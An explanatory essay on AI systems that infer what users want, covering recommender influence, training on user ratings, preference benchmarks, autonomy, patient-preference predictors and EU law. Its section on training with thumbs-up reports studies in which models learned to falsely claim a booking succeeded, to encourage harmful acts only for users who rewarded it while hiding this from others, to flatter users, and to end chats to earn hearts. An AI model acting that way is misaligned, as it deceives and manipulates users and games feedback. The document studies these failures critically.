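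- **By his initial preferences.** The recommender should leave Bob alone, which seems right. But if he was already a believer when it first recorded his preferences, it should keep him one, and convert him again if he ever lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious standard allows only policies that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out any exposure to conspiracy theories. It would also rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does, because people often resist a change they are later glad of.

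We can't tell which kind of change it is from the numbers alone. Every number could be the same if the example used exercises that a patient dreads at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, somebody has to make a judgement that can't be inferred from the behaviour alone.

A company can't avoid the problem by making its system look only one step ahead, because some ways of influencing users work immediately. A recommender built this way will choose clickbait, because it gets a click now and the user loses trust only later.

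### Training on thumbs-up

Pressing a thumbs-up button takes some effort, so a thumbs-up is less likely than silence to come from laziness. AI companies collect these ratings for free and have used them to train language models. But users can rate only what they see, and they rate it right away.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can lead to. They started with a small language model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. The conversations covered therapy, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions.

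In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model reported the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users wanted tickets, but their good ratings showed only that they believed they had them.

In the therapy conversations, some simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to do so. When only 2 per cent of users rated it this way, it learned to recognise them from their background and treated everyone else properly, so its average conversation would have looked fine.

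The team tried adding conventional safety data, which did little even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original.

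The experiments had no human users, so they show what this kind of training can produce, not how often it does so in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated ratings are unrealistic for most people, but they argue that a small minority who rate this way may be enough to produce the same effect.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder failure with real users. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

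Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' ratings. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users go well. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

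### What later studies of approval have found

Meta ran a more controlled version of the same experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart from users, who give one to about one reply in a thousand. The predictions were excellent. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The team then trained chatbots to earn hearts, giving this goal different weights, and tried them on users chosen at random, with at least a million prompts for each version:

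| Weight on earning hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbots learned to end conversations. One replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Hearts increased as predicted, but they had always been an imperfect measure of satisfaction. The team had chosen them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That correlation among users doesn't show that training a chatbot to get more hearts will make anyone more satisfied.

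Both chatbots trained to earn hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports a related bias. Users tend not to rate a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on those ratings scores long answers above clarifying questions. Training on approval can therefore teach an assistant to stop asking what people want, which is a serious defect if it has to infer their desires.

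*CharacterFlywheel* also shows how a company can notice such a problem. In one version, the scoring model Meta used for training scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7 per cent on conversations from staff. When Meta tried this version on the public, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The company now treats an unusually high percentage from the scoring model as a warning and aims for about 60 per cent. This is a useful habit, but Meta found the problem by measuring engagement, which is itself a flawed guide to what people would endorse on reflection.

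People also like replies that may do them harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who got a flattering version felt about 25 per cent more in the right afterwards than those who got a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Some of these people may have been in the right, so being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake. But the ratings favoured the flattering version either way, so a developer can't tell from them which users it misled.

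Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but in a separate set that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. In some conversations, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who regretted the message a week later or told a friend instead.

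### Tests with a written answer

Developers can also test an assistant before release by giving it records of past conversations and asking what the user prefers. To score the test, they need to know the right answer, and they rarely know it for real people. Most of the tests published in 2025 and 2026 therefore use invented users.

*CUPID* (2025) gives a model several past sessions and asks it to infer what the user wants in the current situation. GPT-4o splits the model's answer and a reference preference written for the test into short checklists and compares them, so the model loses marks for both omissions and additions. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) scatters indirect signs of a preference across up to ten simulated conversations. *P-ContextBench* (2026) reports that even leading models still had limited ability to pick up subtle signs in long histories, and an earlier version found that they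 struggled when preferences changed, even if the user had stated them outright.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests assistants that can ask the user questions. One language model plays a user with hidden preferences, and another judges whether the assistant has found them. The assistants could generally find the preferences, but their success varied greatly with the task.

Other tests mainly measure whether a system can use a preference. PrefEval, which *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes, contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request to which it applies, with unrelated conversation in between. A correct reply follows the preference. *BenchPreS* (2026) also tests whether the system can judge if a remembered preference suits the occasion. A fondness for jokes, for example, should affect a message to a friend but not a letter to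 a court.

All these tests score an assistant against a preference that somebody wrote for an invented user, not against a real person's desires or later choices. They are still useful for finding failures, because an assistant that can't find a preference planted in ten conversations is unlikely to find a real one in ten years of email. But a high score doesn't account for most of what makes real people hard to read. An invented user doesn't stay up too late against her better judgement, or like a song less because the assistant has played it too often. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tests whether assistants follow preferences over long periods, lists changing preferences among its omissions and suggests a long-term study with real people as a next step.

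### Better checks

Four methods give better evidence about real users than acceptance or immediate ratings do, although each needs an assumption of its own.

A company can **withhold the action at random**. In the jazz example, 18 of every 100 households turn the music off when it plays by default. If the assistant leaves the music off in another 100 households, chosen at random, 12 turn it on. People in both groups who changed the setting made an effort to get what they wanted, so the share who want jazz is

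12 / (12 + 18) = 0.4

This recovers the true figure of 40 per cent, which acceptance alone did not show. The calculation assumes that people who want jazz and people who don't are equally reluctant to touch the controls. If jazz lovers are more willing to touch them, and half of them turn the jazz on, the estimate rises to 20 / 38, or 53 per cent, which is wrong but much closer to the true figure than 82 per cent. The method works well for small, frequent actions, but badly for an unpaid invoice, because an agent that noticed the invoice and deliberately said nothing would cost its user money.

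**Easy reversal** makes acceptance more informative. If one tap or a spoken "no" stops the music, perhaps only 10 per cent of those who don't want it will put up with it, and acceptance falls to 46 per cent. The company gets better evidence and users hear less music they don't want, so there is little reason not to offer it where possible. It fails when people don't notice the action, as with the Nest thermostat that cooled an empty house. It also fails when the action can't be undone, as with an email that someone has already read.

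Both methods measure what people choose, and Ruth would choose another video every time. A **delayed survey** comes closer to measuring what she would endorse. An assistant that asks on Sunday whether she was glad she watched Tuesday night's videos gives her time to regret them. Similarly, a survey a week later could have caught people who regretted a message only after their conversation with Claude had ended. But the people who reply may not be typical. Suppose 20 of 100 customers regret a purchase an agent made for them, and half of them reply to a survey, compared with a tenth of the satisfied customers. The company gets 10 complaints and 8 positive replies, and wrongly concludes that most of its customers are unhappy.

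A delayed survey also has the problem of Bob's final preferences, because the system may already have changed the people surveyed. The company can reduce this problem by asking the same questions of households for which it withheld the action. If 55 per cent of households say they want jazz after six months of it, and only 40 per cent of the others do, the music probably caused the difference. The company could then apply Elster's test by stopping the music for a while. If the new fans lose interest once they have to choose for themselves, they had probably just got used to it.

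Finally, a company can show users their **stored profile** and ask them to correct it. This is the only one of the four that checks the inference directly. A woman who drinks tea before meetings may be happy with every cup her assistant orders, and she would see that it has missed the reason only when she read "prefers tea in the morning" in her profile. One correction can prevent many later mistakes, although some users may edit a profile to steer their recommendations.

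However, leaving a profile unchanged is another kind of acceptance. Few people will read a long list carefully, and it is easy to agree with a plausible description of oneself. A designer could estimate how many mistakes users miss by briefly adding some false entries, with the participants' consent. If users remove 30 per cent of the false entries and 6 per cent of the system's own entries, then about 20 per cent of the system's entries are probably wrong, provided that its mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. They may be harder to spot, because they come from things the user actually did.

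## What acting on inferred desires does to the user's autonomy

An assistant could pass these checks and still leave its user with less say over her own life. Autonomy, in the definition Brey uses, means forming one's own goals and values, making one's own decisions and acting on them. When the assistant correctly guesses what she wants and provides it, she may not have made any decision herself.

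### Control gained and control lost

Ambient intelligence promised people more control over their surroundings. Brey pointed out in a 2006 article that, paradoxically, they would gain it by handing control to machines. He reads Tennenhouse's case for devices that act unasked as a defence of this exchange, on the grounds that people who give up control of unimportant tasks gain better control of important ones if the devices anticipate their needs correctly. Someone also has to decide which tasks are unimportant, and this differs between people, since some shoppers enjoy choosing vegetables and others find it a chore.

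Brey lists three ways in which smart surroundings can add to a person's control:

- They respond to less effort, like a stereo that starts playing at a snap of the fingers.
- They supply detailed information that suits the person, who can then act more successfully.
- They do what she wants without any deliberate action on her part, which frees her from routine work.

He also lists four ways in which they can take control away:

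- A device misreads her or the situation and does something she doesn't want.
- A device does what she wants in the end, but only after she has corrected it or negotiated with it, because it reads meanings into her behaviour that she never intended.
- Her profile in the device reflects other people's interests as well as her own needs.
- Other people use the data that the device collects to watch her or put pressure on her.

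The finger snap is a command, like clapping to turn on a lamp, so a device can provide the first gain without inferring any desires. Only the third gain requires a machine to infer what someone wants when she has given no deliberate sign. A cautious designer could therefore provide a good part of the promised control while avoiding many of the risks.

Brey also says that people need some courage to overrule a device that is meant to know them well. He quotes Milon Gupta, who was relieved that household appliances were dumb and warned that devices nobody notices physically could become "psychologically obtrusive".

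Brey relates this to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, and positive freedom, being one's own master. He starts from these definitions but then links positive freedom to control over one's environment and negative freedom to control over one's own thoughts and decisions, the reverse of what readers of Berlin would expect. Without the labels, his point is that a device can obstruct what a person is trying to do and can also take over her judgement about what to do.

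### Distrusting the machine or distrusting oneself

Supporters of ambient intelligence replied that good design would prevent these losses. Brey thinks such a design would have to be right nearly all the time, let users easily change what it did, and keep third parties out. He doubts that any device could be so reliable, because people often don't know what they want, can't foresee every situation and change their minds.

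Brey then supposes that a device could infer its owner's desires well, and finds a new problem. After a very complicated calculation, the device infers that its owner wants to hear a 1920s jazz tune at high volume, or to order two hundred bottles of Chardonnay, and it can't explain why. If she disagrees, she has to choose between her own judgement and a machine that "may or may not know her better than she does herself". Brey thinks she loses control either way, because a device that infers badly will often act against her wishes, and one that infers well may be impossible to hold to account.

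Suppose that 90 per cent of the time the device correctly predicts which of two options she will be glad of, and that she predicts correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The device will be right in 18 of those and she will be right in 8. She would do better to follow it, but it is right only 69 per cent of the time when they disagree. In most of the cases it gets right, she would have been right on her own. If she is also right 90 per cent of the time, she and the device are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

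The dilemma is less severe than it was in 2006, because a language model can give reasons. An agent might say that eighty people have accepted an invitation to her party and that the last party ran out of wine. The explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the order, but she can count the replies herself. She can settle some disagreements easily, for example by playing the jazz tune for a minute. Brey's problem remains serious for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, and for conclusions that rest on thousands of small clues nobody could check.

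### What is still wrong if the machine is always right

Many complaints about these systems are actually about their mistakes. To set those aside, suppose Nadia has a personal agent that is never wrong about what she would endorse on reflection.

Even an agent that never orders a meal Nadia would send back may need to ask her first. A friend who takes her car without asking, correctly sure that she would have agreed, has still taken a liberty. Nadia may want a say in some decisions even when her answer is not in doubt, so the agent has to be right about which decisions she wants to make herself, as well as about what she would decide.

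Søraker and Brey worry that users will have to behave predictably and overtly. This worry would disappear if the agent understood Nadia whatever she did, but not if it were right only because she had settled into routines and typed every plan into her calendar. The agent could be equally accurate in both cases, so even a perfect accuracy score could depend on users having stopped doing anything unusual.

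An agent can also wrong a user by replacing her deliberation, even when it infers her desires perfectly. Suppose Nadia has job offers in Leeds and Bristol, and the agent accepts the one in Leeds, which she would have chosen after a fortnight's thought. She has the right job, but she hasn't worked out why it is right. She can't explain it to her partner, who will have to move too, and she has fewer reasons to draw on in the first bad month. If people construct preferences from their reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, Nadia may have had no preference for the agent to infer until she thought the choice through. How much this wrong matters depends on the decision, and a user loses little when an agent chooses her bin bags.

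An agent might instead tell Nadia what she wants and leave the decision to her. It would be useful for her to learn that she has turned down every management post for ten years, and Brey accepts that correct inferences can make people more autonomous by improving their self-understanding. But a prediction may come true because she hears it. If the agent tells her she will prefer Leeds, she may stop looking at flats in Bristol, and the agent's perfect record would then be partly its own doing, as with recommenders that shift their users' preferences. Brey goes further and argues that a machine that can tell us what we want is "still, in a way, our master", even if it obeys us. That seems too strong, because the same argument would apply to a perceptive sister. The effect on Nadia's autonomy depends on whether she weighs the statement as evidence or accepts it as settled.

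More accurate inference does least to prevent the fifth wrong, which is serving somebody else's interests in the user's name. Brey imagines a bathroom mirror that tells its owner, George, that he and his wife look tired, and offers them eight days in Hawaii for $900 if he presses "yes" within ten minutes. The mirror may be right that George is tired and would enjoy Hawaii. He might have been just as glad to work fewer hours, but no company pays to have the mirror suggest that. Brey expects devices to highlight needs that firms can profit from and to play down the rest. He also expects firms to seek influence over the inference, because people trust a personalised device more than an advertisement.

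More accurate inference can leave the user worse off. Suppose a flight normally costs $180, and Nadia's agent has correctly inferred that she would pay up to $300 to be at her mother's birthday. If the airline obtains that figure, it can charge her $299. She would have paid less if the agent had badly underestimated how much she cared about going.

The third party may be a seller, but Brey also mentions insurers, employers who own the devices their staff use, and the state. In one example, a car refuses to open its door because the driver has stopped in a no-parking zone. Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas discussed such machines in 2006 under the name "technology paternalism", and Brey reports a proposal by Jürgen Bohn and colleagues that they should at least have a manual override. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes a similar warning about medicine, that doctors could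 return to paternalism if AI is seen as an all-knowing machine that nobody should doubt. It is harder to object to a system that overrides its user supposedly to serve his deeper wishes than to a car that openly acts against what its driver wants.

### The case for delegating

People often hand decisions to others without becoming less autonomous. Someone who hires an accountant, for example, has chosen to spend her time on other things. Delegating to software can work the same way. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (Mithun MK, 2026) describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing away groceries he had forgotten about. He is building an agent that scans what he buys and reminds him to use it before it goes off. The system also summarises the previous day's important emails. Agents like his usually work from a file that sets out, among other things, what they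 must not do without asking. Kurian chose the problem and is building the solution, and it would be odd to say that he was exercising his autonomy when he forgot his groceries.

Most users have much less influence over their agents. Brey cites Marc Langheinrich's warning that consent means little when the only alternative is to go without. Somebody who has to accept sensors to enter a public building can refuse only in theory. An employee whose firm runs every calendar through an agent is in a similar position. Users can also come to delegate more without deciding to. Nadia might approve an agent to pay her bills and find three years later that it is also answering her brother's messages, which she can't remember choosing. Her original choice supports her autonomy only while she knows roughly what she has handed over and can take it back without great difficulty.

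The case for inference is strongest for people who have trouble making themselves understood. *Autonomy Benefits and Risks of Assistive Technologies* (2018) discusses people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and argues that technology can help them communicate their preferences and help carers interpret them. For a man who speaks very little, a device that learns which sound means he wants to go outside could give him more control than he has when a carer must guess. But the paper warns that such a device could misrepresent his experience, or steer his attention to create preferences that suit its designers or his carers. He may be less able than most users to object. One precaution is to act on the inference in a way he can accept or refuse, such as opening the door and seeing whether he goes out.

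Many older people would accept a loss of privacy or control to avoid moving into care. Participants in the discussion forums reported in *Older Adults' Perspectives of Smart Technologies to Support Aging at Home* (2022) often resisted smart devices, but indicated they would probably accept them later if the devices kept them independent. A review, *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home* (2025), distinguishes this independence from autonomy. For example, a woman can manage without a carer because a sensor system in her flat reminds her to take her pills, even though her son had it installed without asking her.

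### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors and relatives in hospitals regularly have to act on inferred desires because the patient can't speak. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive (written instructions for such a situation), and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Under the standard of substituted judgment, whoever decides for her should choose as she would have chosen.

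*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives deciding for a patient misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Many relatives also suffer stress and guilt about the decision. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that would use a public survey of treatment choices to estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age and sex. Critics objected that a patient's life would then depend on what other people like her wanted.

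Earp and colleagues propose to use S's own data instead. They would further train a large language model on her emails, social media posts, medical records and any questionnaires she had answered about her values. The model, which they call a "digital psychological twin", would then predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much say her family should have), and how sure she would be. Ideally, patients would give permission in advance and could exclude sources such as old posts.

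Nobody has finished and tested this version, but researchers have tried simpler ones. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They tried a model with only demographic facts, one with the kind of data found in health records, and one with richer personal information. All three predicted better than the participants' partners. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between two treatments and asked it to predict others. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team used choices between donor kidneys. Both GPT-4 studies used synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers.

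| Who or what predicts | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, in the systematic review | Real people in hypothetical cases | about 67% |
| Best model of Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, after 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, after 5 earlier choices | 605 synthetic kidney patients | 80.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the questions differ in difficulty. If 65 per cent of people want resuscitation, a rule that always answers "yes" is right 65 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual. The synthetic kidney patients also choose according to a statistical formula, which probably makes them easier to predict than real, frightened people. The Swiss result is the most useful because it compares a model's predictions with partners' predictions for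 the same people and the same question.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted each person's answers to survey questions. The paper suggests that an accuracy of about 85 per cent would beat most relatives by a wide margin, but the study's 85 per cent is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they repeated 80 per cent of them, the model matched 68 per cent, which is about as accurate as relatives are at predicting medical choices. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that the model in that study was given the whole interview when it answered, while the proposed predictor would be trained on years of scattered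 text and might do worse.

Several critics think that even accurate predictions would not be enough to respect a patient's autonomy. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that respecting her autonomy means understanding her reasons, and that only another autonomous being can fully do so. They also doubt that relatives would feel free to reject a prediction from the personalised predictor (P4) if it had a better record than their own: "De facto, the P4 will decide, not the surrogate." Both later helped to build the Swiss model. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, agrees that delivering the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting autonomy. He would justify such tools by other benefits, such as honouring a patient's identity and easing the burden on families.

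Earp and colleagues reply that the demand for understanding holds a machine to a higher standard than a relative. If a grandson knows that his grandfather would refuse treatment in a long coma, doctors will take that seriously even if the grandson doesn't know why. This answers the demand for understanding but not Starke and Jox's point about pressure, because a doctor can question the grandson and may doubt his memory, whereas a percentage on a screen looks objective.

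Marchegiani argues that either S's messages contain real evidence about S's wishes, in which case her family should read it themselves, or they don't, in which case the model will fill the gap with what people in general say and put it in S's style. She proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date and context, so that relatives can see whether S was joking. Her argument leaves out an intermediate case, in which S made two hundred remarks that are each weak evidence but together point one way. A model might weigh them better than a tired husband could. Starting with the search tool would still be wise, because the family can check what it finds, and because Earp and colleagues' own example of a good explanation is a model citing a particular email from 1990.

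In the 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also change the predictor's aim, which is now to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, a patient terrified of needles might refuse an injection that she would be glad to have had. The aim is reasonable, but the accuracy figures above don't measure it, because they compare predictions with what people said they would choose. When S was well, nobody recorded her deeper values in a form that could show which treatment fits them, and if she recovers, the experience may have changed them.

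Funer and Hempeler explain why even a perfect prediction would rank below an advance directive. They draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because the person makes the choice by writing it. A prediction that she would have refused treatment, however reliable, is not a refusal. But most people never write a directive, despite decades of encouragement. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the predictor draft a directive while the person is healthy, so that she can correct and sign it. That would turn an inference into a decision, as long as she reads the draft properly before approving it.

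S can't deliberate, so a predictor doesn't take deliberation away from her, and with or without one, somebody has to guess what she would want. The argument for prediction is therefore stronger for her than for Nadia, who could be asked. Third parties are still a problem, because a hospital or an insurer saves money when a model predicts that a patient would refuse expensive care. That is a good reason to keep both out of the model's design.

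### What European law requires

European Union law deals with inferred desires mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes the automated use of personal data to predict someone's preferences, interests or behaviour. Profiling is legal, but it gives people certain rights:

- They can ask for a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them.
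- They can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must stop. If it profiles them for other purposes on the grounds of its own legitimate interests, it can continue after an objection only if it has compelling reasons.
- They can refuse to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions that a contract makes necessary, and for those that another law authorises with safeguards. Where consent or a contract is the basis, they can still ask for a person to review the decision.

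The EU right not to be subject to fully automated decisions covers serious ones, such as refusing someone a loan, but normally not the choice of a user's next video. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice widen the protection. In 2022 it held that data that indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation deserve the same strict protection as data that state it, so an agent that infers an illness or a sexual preference from purchases may fall under the stricter rules. In 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling.

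The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Regulators don't have to prove intent, but the system must seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. George's bathroom mirror would probably be legal under these rules, since a holiday he enjoys does him no significant harm. If the ten-minute deadline were made up, ordinary consumer law would forbid it.

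The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply this to evidence from the body, such as a face or a voice, and not to the wording of an email. A call centre therefore can't use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. Tiredness counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a lorry may have a system that detects when the driver is drowsy. A desire isn't an emotion either, so the ban doesn't apply to an employer whose software infers from calendars and messages that someone wants to leave, though the employer still has to comply with the GDPR.

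Both laws are under revision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to cut businesses' costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital rules (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Its changes to the AI Act mainly concern other matters, such as when the duties for high-risk systems begin. The GDPR protects inferred preferences only if they count as personal data. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on the GDPR on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the present definition of personal data but clarify the rules for data that companies have stripped of direct identifiers (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). They must still agree on a text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating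 stance*), and the existing GDPR rules apply until the two sides adopt one.
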